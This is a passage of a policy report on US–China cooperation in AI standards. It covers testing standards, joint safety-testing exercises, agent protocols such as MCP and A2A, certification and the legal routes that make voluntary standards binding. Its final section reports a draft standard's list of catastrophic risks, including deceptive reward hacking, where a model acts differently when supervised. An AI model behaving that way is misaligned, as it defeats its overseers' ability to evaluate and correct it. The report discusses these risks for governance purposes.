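| 2 | How to apply existing software-testing standards to AI | Published in 2025 |
| 3 | Checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose | Draft in January 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming for any kind of AI | In development in January 2026 |
| 8 | Quality and safety of generative AI that answers written prompts in text | Working draft in June 2026 |

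Part 2 describes how to choose tests based on a system's risks. It covers tests of both the data and the model, and explains how to document them using templates from ordinary software testing. If laboratories in Beijing and Boston both used these templates, they could at least understand each other's records.

Part 8 comes closest to the example of the 200 harmful requests. It is a technical specification that was already being developed when Singapore's agencies presented it in April 2026 as a new international standard. A stage code in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* shows that voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, and DIN gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date.

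The proposers wanted laboratories to assess generative AI consistently and reproducibly, according to *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the British standards body BSI's copy of the proposal. But they chose a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that sets no quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Laboratories A and B could probably both comply and still publish results of 6 and 15 per cent, although they would have to document how they reached them.

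There are sensible reasons for leaving numbers out. Two hundred prompts might be plenty for a recipe chatbot but far too few for one that gives medical advice, and fixed numbers would soon be out of date. A text without numbers is also easier for every delegation to accept, which may partly explain why the series has caused little dispute.

Red teaming is harder to standardise than benchmarking. A benchmark has fixed questions, so two laboratories can repeat it exactly. Red teamers change their approach as the model responds, and a skilled team will find more failures than a beginner even if both follow the same procedure. A standard could require red teamers to record their time, tools and number of attempts, but that would not make their failure counts equivalent. Part 8 also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes attacks such as tampering with training data.

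### Tests that each country runs for itself

China published standards for large AI models, GB/T 45288, in 2025. The three parts cover general requirements, testing metrics and methods, and how to assess the maturity of a company's model services. CESI calls the series the country's first national framework for evaluating large models. According to SESEC, it sets a "nation-wide unified benchmark" and supports two Chinese regulations, one on synthetic media and one on generative AI services, so a Chinese score is relevant to legal compliance as well as quality. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts. The mirror committee is preparing further parts on computer vision, code, speech and models that handle several kinds of media.

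Yang Lei of CESI told the mirror committee in December 2025 that China had previously taken its testing methods from abroad. He described a move to a "closed-loop AI ecosystem", in which China develops its own chips, models and tests. This move is in tension with China's leading role in SC 42's testing work, much like its plan for a separate national text on the risks of generative AI.

American work on testing is less centralised. NIST is piloting "zero drafts", early texts that it gathers comments on before a formal committee takes them up. This should help committees reach consensus faster, according to ANSI (2026). In July 2025 NIST published an outline for a draft on testing and evaluation. The approach introduces American ideas to the committees early.

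The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, can issue guidance without a committee's agreement. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models, covering how to choose and run a benchmark and report the results. This is closer to what laboratories A and B need than a general framework, but it is voluntary. According to Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the centre, now called CAISSI because its title refers to superintelligence, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

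NIST has also started a programme called AITE that tests models on data their developers have not seen and publishes the results. It uses the same data and metrics for every model, and its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Using a single tester removes most of the differences between laboratories and keeps the questions secret. But Chinese and American government agencies are unlikely to accept each other as that tester.

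Governments can also use test results to compete with each other. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American models. The Commerce Department presented the findings as proof of American dominance. Whatever the quality of the tests, Chinese officials had little reason to see them as a shared effort.

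### Who has run the same tests

The best model for a joint exercise is the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so members ran shared tests and examined why their results differed.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Members compared AI graders with human ones and checked whether the test language affected results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). They gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the AI graders also varied. A laboratory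 that tests only in English could therefore report a lower failure rate than one that tests the same model in Mandarin, even if both ran their tests correctly.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), members tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity threats, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests.

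No Chinese institute is listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK for the third, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the same members for the second. The United States is also missing from both lists, although it helped found the network and took part in the first exercise in 2024. Part 8 of the ISO/IEC series cites the first two exercises as examples of current practice, so Chinese experts in SC 42 are now helping to write a standard that draws on tests in which China did not take part.

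One obstacle is that China lacks an obvious counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it did not seem set up to test advanced models itself. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026 that China still had no central body like the American one and that several ministries and agencies shared oversight.

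Chinese and Western companies report scores on many of the same public benchmarks, but each company usually runs the tests itself, with its own prompts and settings. American and Chinese companies have both submitted results under common rules to MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware from the industry consortium MLCommons. Speed is easier to compare than safety, however, because it has an agreed unit of measurement. In 2024, SC 42 agreed to set up a formal liaison with MLCommons and named five representatives, none of them from China.

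There appears to be no published exercise in which Chinese and Western government institutes ran the same safety tests and compared the results.

### How promising testing is

Advocates of US–China cooperation on AI often propose starting with testing. They argue that the two governments can agree on how to count harmful answers even if they disagree about which answers are harmful, and that a counting method reveals no secrets. Both governments also need reliable tests for their own purposes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the two sides would work on sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

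The record in SC 42 supports part of this. The two countries share the editing of the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213, and neither opposed creating the 42119 series. Singapore is a useful sponsor for Part 8 because it has working relations with both countries and does not compete with either for leadership in AI.

The argument is weaker for scoring, which can depend on values. The laboratories in the example disagreed about partial compliance, which is not a purely technical question when the request is for help organising a protest. Because China and the United States list different harms, a Chinese and an American grader may mark the same answer differently. The two countries could still compare scores on harms that both prohibit, such as fraud, if they reported each harm separately instead of in one total.

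Commercial interests also complicate cooperation, which should be easier on test methods than on published results. Companies in both countries benefit from a common test method because they can test once for several markets, but a common ranking helps whoever comes first. The DeepSeek evaluation suggests how governments might use such a ranking.

Cooperation has a better record on vocabulary than on testing so far, since China has already adopted the international terms. Testing is probably the most promising of the subjects where most of the work remains, at least for ordinary harms. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, would be much harder to share.

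A joint exercise would not need a new standard. Institutes in the two countries could test identical copies of a downloadable model, such as one of Alibaba's or Meta's, with the same 200 requests about fraud. They could then exchange every answer and grade to find out how much of the difference between their scores came from the scoring rule. They would keep only the questions secret, and could publish those afterwards.

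## Agent protocols written outside the formal committees

Companies can release an AI model without following any test standard, but an AI agent needs a protocol, an agreed set of messages and steps, to communicate with other companies' software. The two most widely adopted protocols came from American companies. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024, and Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. Chinese companies now build on both, while the Chinese government has published its own national series of protocols.

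### One booking across two countries

If an engineer in Boston asks her company's agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair in Shanghai, that agent may have to work with one that a Shanghai travel agency runs on a Chinese platform.

1. **Finding the other agent.** Under A2A, the agency publishes an "agent card", a short file on its website that lists what its agent can do and how to reach it. The Boston agent can read the card if it already knows the address. Finding an agent it has never heard of is harder.
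2. **Proving identity.** Each agent has to show whom it acts for. The card names the login methods the agency accepts, which typically issue a token, a digital pass with limited rights. The token might allow bookings of up to $3,000 but no access to the engineer's email.
3. **Handing over the task.** The Boston agent sends the request, and the agency's agent opens a task with its own identifier. Both use the identifier for questions, progress reports and the finished itinerary.
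4. **Calling a tool.** The agency's agent uses MCP to search an airline's booking system. The system supplies a list of its tools and the inputs each one needs, so the agency doesn't have to write special code for that airline.
5. **Changing the plan.** The engineer cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. The instruction has to reach the hotel's agent through the agency's without affecting the airline booking.

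Without a common protocol, somebody has to write connecting code for every pairing of an agent with a service. Ten agents that each use the same 30 services would need 300 connectors. With one protocol, each of the 40 programs has to support it only once.

Existing technology handles the last step poorly. Engineers from Cisco and Alibaba jointly presented a similar case in Vienna in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). They pointed out that HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, treats each request separately, and that WebSocket, a common choice for live connections, cannot close one part of an exchange while leaving the rest open.

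### Who governs MCP and A2A

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025). In such a fund, member companies pay for a particular set of projects. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation, and by October 2026 A2A was also a project of the new foundation.

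All eight Platinum members at the Agentic AI Foundation's launch were American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)). Huawei and Lenovo joined one level down, at Gold, in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)). Alibaba followed in August, when the foundation had 247 members (Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026)). Linux Foundation funds usually give each top-level member a board seat and let lower levels elect a few shared representatives. If this one does the same, each Chinese company has less say over the money than each American founder. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services (Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

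Board seats have less influence on a protocol's text, because anyone can propose a change to an open-source project and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. Chinese companies also bring their own projects. In October 2026 Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which provides isolated environments for running agents, alongside projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)).

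Huawei joined while it was on the Entity List, which does not bar American organisations from admitting listed companies as members. Published code falls outside the export rules. Closed meetings between members are less clearly safe, because the 2024 exclusion covers standards work and a lawyer might doubt that every software project qualifies.

### The IETF and the ITU

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no member countries or companies. Engineers take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, and a text advances when the working group's chairs judge that there is rough consensus.

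Alibaba reported on the IETF's agent work at the Beijing symposium of April 2026, and one of its engineers, Dapeng Liu, has helped to lead that work. He was among nine people who asked the IETF to start a working group on agent communication. Their request, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), lists addresses at Chinese companies for five of the nine, three of them at Huawei. Two of the Huawei engineers work for its Canadian subsidiary. Suresh Krishnan, who edited the request, works for Cisco. He and Liu also wrote a draft framework with engineers from Nokia and China Mobile, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Sarker, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The draft has no official standing, since anyone may submit one, but American and Chinese engineers wrote it jointly without any government appointing them.

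A session in Shenzhen in March 2026 surveyed the agent work under way at the IETF, the Linux Foundation and other bodies (Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026)). A later session in Vienna on 23 July drew 368 attendees (IETF). In a non-binding show of hands, 158 people thought the IETF was the right place for the work and 30 did not. Attendees favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38, so the chairs sent the scope back to the mailing list for revision.

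The minutes don't record votes by country, but the objections in them were technical. One speaker asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when both already worked at scale. Stephen Farrell said nobody had shown that agents could safely pass on the complicated information about who had authorised what, and suggested waiting for a working example. Someone from the MCP project had proposed a change to the draft charter, which Liu took as a sign of willingness to cooperate. Implementation may also be a problem, since the minutes show that 137 people offered to write or review documents but only 42 said they would implement the protocols.

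The draft charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", so the group would work on how agents connect but not on whether they behave safely once connected. It would leave identity and permissions to other IETF groups. Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether any of those groups would record an agent's lasting owner, since login credentials expire and an audit is useful only if it can establish who was responsible.

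Governments have no seats in the IETF, but they can affect who comes to its meetings. At its Shenzhen meeting, Chinese law required users of the IETF's unfiltered network to authenticate themselves (IETF). Some participants also worried that company travel and device-security rules would keep important engineers away. The IETF's board also reviewed its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco because US entry conditions had changed. In March 2025 it decided not to move the meeting without clear evidence of a problem (IETF). Online attendance helps when people can't travel, but it makes informal bargaining harder.

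The ITU, where governments hold seats, has an initiative on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Its co-chair, Debora Comparin, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) that Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards, though she was not describing an agreed text. Companies are less likely to adopt a protocol from the ITU because many Western firms have left its standards work.

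### The Chinese series and the American initiative

China started its own work on agent protocols with an initiative that CESI and more than 80 organisations launched at the World AI Conference in 2025. In June 2026 SAC presented the result, GB/Z 185-2026, as seven guidance documents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives the number as eight and lists Huawei among 27 organisations chosen to test the protocols.

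The seven parts cover the general architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, discovery, interaction and tool use, in roughly the same order as the Shanghai booking. The main difference from A2A is how agents prove who they are. A registration provider checks each agent, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The ministry acknowledges MCP and A2A but says they do not fully meet the industry's needs and have not produced an international consensus.

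The series is voluntary for now. SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests (SESEC, *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, 2026), so agents operating in China might soon need a Chinese code. Organisers of a promotional conference in July issued more than 2,000 codes and announced English, Russian and Arabic versions of the series (Lin and Zhang, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, 2026). In November CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, led 20 organisations in issuing a "self-discipline" pact on agents. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among them, and the pact's eight measures include shared infrastructure and compatibility between platforms (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

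The American government has not written a protocol. In February 2026 CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on identity and authorisation by April. Both governments therefore treat identity as an unsolved problem, but China had already chosen a registration system while the United States was still collecting comments.

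### One system or two

Chinese companies' products suggest convergence on shared agent protocols. Alibaba Cloud offers functions from more than 60 of its products in MCP-compatible forms, according to a company announcement in Zawya, *Alibaba Cloud unveils advanced agentic AI ecosystem for global customers*. In September 2026 Huawei launched an agent platform with more than 5,000 general-purpose MCP tools and resources, and its open-source version also supports A2A. *Ungovernable By Definition* (2026), an AI Central commentary on these launches, adds that the chips and clouds beneath the platforms have almost nothing in common with American ones.

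Having two message formats would be a minor problem, because a gateway, a program that translates between protocols, could let the Boston agent send its request in A2A and the Shanghai agent receive it in the Chinese format. Companies prefer a common protocol for the reasons set out in the coordination game, but they could manage with two.

A gateway can copy the Shanghai agent's identity code into an American message, but the code helps the Boston company only if that company trusts the registrar that issued it. The Chinese side would have the same difficulty with an American login. If the codes become mandatory, the Boston company may have to register its agent in China and tell a Chinese provider who owns the agent. Washington could object on security grounds, and it has already ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Sharing a protocol therefore does not guarantee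 market access.

US and Chinese agents will most likely use common or translatable messages but separate national identity systems. Huawei helped write the Chinese series and also sells a platform that runs on MCP, which supports this forecast. The forecast would be wrong if China made its whole protocol compulsory, or if the two countries agreed to recognise each other's registrars.

### How these bodies compare with SC 42

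| | SC 42 | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts whom national bodies or liaison organisations appoint | Any individual | Member companies on the board; anyone can propose code |
| Speed | Up to 36 months to reach the approval stage, plus extensions | No fixed limit; still debating the scope of its agent work in July 2026 | Took over working protocols; ten projects within a year |
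| Government influence | Through national bodies, funding and experts | Mainly through travel and meeting rules, and state-owned companies | Mainly through the companies |
| Exposure to export controls | Private drafts depend on the 2024 exclusion | Low, because the work is public | Low for published code, less clear for closed meetings |

The clearest advantage of open-source projects is speed. A2A reached version 1.0 about a year after its release, whereas SC 42's specification on the risks of generative AI was still a committee draft more than two years after SAC proposed it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a company can publish a protocol before anyone else agrees to it, while a national body has to consult first. China's agent series also took less than a year, so a government can work quickly when it doesn't need foreign consent.

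The work outside SC 42 helps American and Chinese engineers stay in contact. Cisco's and Alibaba's staff can solve a problem together in public, and they could probably continue if SC 42 closed to one country. Continuing would be hard if the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company or Beijing ordered Chinese participants to stop.

The open bodies are a weaker link between governments than SC 42. When SC 42 approves a text, the US and Chinese national bodies have both studied it, and each can adopt it at home, as China did with the standard on AI management systems. Alibaba's membership of a foundation doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and China's industry ministry promoted a separate series while Chinese companies were adopting MCP. But if engineers mostly use documents from elsewhere, SC 42 could keep its diplomatic value and still have little effect on how agents work.

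A protocol written outside the formal committees can still become an international standard, because JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, can put an outside specification to a vote of national bodies without redrafting it from scratch. The Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. MCP or A2A could follow, giving China's national body a vote on a protocol that Chinese companies already use. SESEC expects China to take its own agent protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU once they have matured at home. If both sides submitted texts, national bodies would have to choose between them or publish both, and identity would probably be the hardest part to settle.

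## How a voluntary standard comes to bind a company

A company that ignores a popular agent protocol cuts itself off from other companies' software. Ignoring ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has no consequences until a customer, a court or a government gives the company a reason to follow it. Any of the three can make a voluntary standard binding in practice.

### Contracts and public purchasing

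The simplest route is a contract. A hospital group that buys scheduling software can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the supplier loses the certificate, it has broken the contract, and the group can claim damages or end the contract. The supplier may then demand the same certificate from the company that provides its AI model.

Governments can do this on a larger scale because they buy so much. The US Defense Department, for example, requires many contractors to follow NIST's guidelines for protecting sensitive information. NIST cannot compel a private company to follow them, but the Justice Department can sue a contractor that falsely claims to have done so.

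A contract binds only companies that want the customer's business. A developer that lets anyone download its model, as Alibaba and Meta have done, may never negotiate with most of the people who use it.

### What a certificate proves

ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pays a certification body, such as BSI or SGS, to audit it. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. In the United States this is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and in China it is the China National Accreditation Service. Both belong to an international arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so an American customer may accept a certificate from a Chinese auditor if the arrangement covers the standard.

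ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for auditors of management systems. The auditors first check whether the company is ready, mainly from its documents, and then whether staff do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a new full audit every three years. A certification body may not certify a system it recently helped design.

SC 42 added rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. The rules include competence criteria for auditors because the certification market is new, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Accreditation bodies can also use the document to assess certification bodies (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006*, 2025). Amazon Web Services and Anthropic announced their certificates before these rules came out, so their auditors had only the general rules and whatever the accreditation bodies added.

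A certificate is evidence that the company's management system met the requirements at the time of the audit, within the scope printed on the certificate. That scope may cover only one product line. Auditors also work from samples. If 20 of a company's 400 risk assessments are defective, an auditor who reads 20 at random has about a 35 per cent chance of missing all the defective ones.

The certificate does not prove that a model is safe. Each company sets its own limits on risk, so two developers could hold equally valid certificates even if one tolerates a hundred times as many dangerous answers as the other.

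SC 42 has started work that deals more directly with AI systems themselves. At Versailles in 2024, its members unanimously set up a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. SC 42 gave the group a project, now numbered ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design schemes for assessing AI systems. It will offer a framework and guidance, so somebody else will still have to write the tests and set the pass marks.

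### Courts and reasonable care

In American law, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Either side can cite voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Compliance helps the defendant but doesn't settle the question. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs with no working radio to receive the weather forecast lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

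Somebody harmed by a chatbot's advice could cite ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, to argue that the developer should have looked for the danger beforehand. It would not matter that Chinese experts helped write the guidance. Under a related rule in Chinese law, a product that fails a national or industry safety standard counts as defective, though it is less clear that a chatbot is a product.

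Courts act only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued. No court in the United States or China appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer followed an SC 42 standard. Until one does, the standards probably influence companies mainly through the advice of their lawyers and insurers.

### Europe's harmonised standards and their delays

The EU's AI Act sets broad legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for these systems at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system built to one of these standards is presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission has found that the standard accurately reflects the law and has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard. A company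 may use another method, but it then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

This system depends on standards that arrived late. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
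| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems, partly because of the missing standards |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery |

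To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if national members approved it at the enquiry stage. Members' comments would then be left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. Progress has still been slow. The risk management standard went out for enquiry only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned date for the cybersecurity standard.

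EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, meaning the policies and records a company uses to make sure its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard "a fundamental step" towards showing compliance. The standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but the European committee, JTC 21, wrote its own text, partly because ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's definition lets a company measure risk against its own objectives, whereas the act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still neglect the people its system affects, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the act's presumption of conformity.

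SC 42's work can still enter European law when JTC 21 takes over an international text. The best candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers how AI systems should log events so that investigators can later see what happened. Members settled its scope unanimously at Versailles. Its editor, Adam Leon Smith, described it as moving through the European system alongside the "home-grown" quality standard (Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). As of October 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was not yet a harmonised standard.

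Standards committees also face more public scrutiny once their texts have legal force. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which publishers normally sell (European Commission (2024)). In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). One complainant had already questioned the Commission about the mix of experts in JTC 21 (European Ombudsman). Committees whose members compromise in private may find this harder once outsiders can follow the drafts.

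The largest gap is in general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The act allows harmonised standards for them, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### China's path from voluntary to expected

China can make a standard mandatory by decree, as it did with the standard for labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. More often it starts with a voluntary standard and adds pressure in stages.

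GB/T 46347, the standard for grading a company's AI risk management, is at an early stage of this process. SESEC sees an established pattern in which pilot assessments, such as those CESI has announced, turn voluntary standards into conditions of market access in practice. It advises European companies to expect state-affiliated and large private customers to request an assessment. This is a forecast, and SESEC did not report any company that had lost business because it had no grade.

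China's safety standard for generative AI services is officially voluntary, but a provider that ignored it would have little chance of launching a public chatbot. Providers must file public chatbots with the internet regulator, and the standard sets out the safety assessment that supports the filing.

A company can also bind itself by declaring that it follows a standard. China's Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and their products and services must meet the technical requirements they disclose. If a Chinese developer declared that it followed the national edition of ISO/IEC 42001, regulators could hold it to that commitment.

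Companies can resist a standard before it becomes binding. At a workshop in Beijing in April 2026, a draft on a common programming model for different AI chips drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many major chip makers could not meet its requirements.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to follow a safety standard. California was the first state to act, with a 2025 law covering companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (DLA Piper (2025)). New York and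 Illinois have since passed laws on the same template.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to standards, so a developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining why it uses few international ones. But developers also have to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then stops could be penalized, much as a Chinese company could under the Standardization Law. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to promise as little as possible. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should instead let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards.

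Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires developers above the revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, to check their compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The audits could create demand for common audit standards, which SC 42 could help develop.

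International standards could also affect whom California's law covers. Each year a state agency must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions that determine the law's coverage, and it must consider thresholds in international standards (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). SC 42's draft definition of a large language model currently contains no threshold for the agency to consider.

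### The trade rule

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments, not companies, to base product rules on international standards, except where a standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. Governments benefit from complying, because Article 2.5 requires other members to presume that a rule that follows an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

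Peru used the rule to win a WTO case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In ruling for Peru, the WTO's Appellate Body also accepted that a text can count as an international standard even if members did not adopt it by consensus. This helps SC 42, where some projects go ahead over objections. But the Appellate Body put the burden on the complaining country to show that the standard would be effective and appropriate.

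In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption method, WAPI, although the IEEE already had a Wi-Fi standard. American officials called this a trade barrier, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the national bodies in ISO and the IEC rejected it and approved the IEEE's method. The United States never brought a WTO case, so political pressure probably mattered more than Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

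The rule is even weaker for AI. It covers products, and a chatbot used over the internet is more likely to count as a service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. A government can also invoke national security as a legitimate aim. And because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, it has had too few members to hear cases since late 2019, so a government that loses a first ruling can usually appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

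### Which route reaches developers in both countries

Certification required by contract is the only route that already works in both countries. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, American developers hold certificates, and both countries have accreditation bodies. A multinational bank could demand the same certificate from Anthropic and Alibaba without asking either government. The certificate would be evidence of orderly management, but each developer would have chosen its own limits on risk.

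If the European Commission cites the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, American and Chinese companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe will have a strong legal reason to keep logs the way American, Chinese and other experts agreed. The obligation would come from a third party, which may make it easier for both to accept. It would not apply to systems sold only at home, and without a standardisation request for general-purpose models, it would not cover developers of the most capable models simply for developing them.

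Domestic law could bind those developers to a common standard, but only if each country separately chose the same one. An American company could name a joint testing standard in the framework it publishes under California law, and a Chinese regulator could require China's national edition of it. Neither country would have to keep the requirement if the other dropped it.

For testing, the obvious candidate is Part 8 of SC 42's testing series, which covers generative AI. But unless its drafters set minimums, a developer required to follow it in the US or China could still choose how many tests to run and what score to accept.

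## Whether standards can carry work on catastrophic risk

Advocates of the standards channel hope that it can also support work on catastrophic risk. American and Chinese engineers have written a little on the subject together in SC 42, and their companies and governments have written much more separately. A testing standard with no minimum number of tests may be good enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it is much less reassuring for testing whether a model could help somebody make a nerve agent.

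### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in SC 42's texts

TS 25568, the Chinese-led specification on generative AI, names catastrophic risks more directly than any other SC 42 text. Its early draft, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, included the objective that generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment. Under that objective, the draft listed easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and help with hacking, malware and phishing. It added that generative AI could already find weaknesses in hardware and software and write code to exploit them.

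Loss of control comes under another objective, human autonomy, which includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". The drafters gave two examples. In deceptive reward hacking, a model learns to act differently when people supervise it because this earns higher scores in training. In auto-induced distributional shift, a model changes the inputs it will later receive. For example, a news app might make its readers' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict. The drafters linked deceptive behaviour to reinforcement learning with human feedback, a common method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. They assigned that risk to the companies that develop or adapt the model and to their data suppliers.

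Western AI safety researchers have the same worries, and an engineer from Alibaba led the project. But the list of risks is long and unranked. A single objective covers nuclear weapons, obscene content and "value lock-in", the risk that AI fixes today's values in place. Since the draft's sections on risk analysis were still empty, a company could have dealt with each risk in a sentence.

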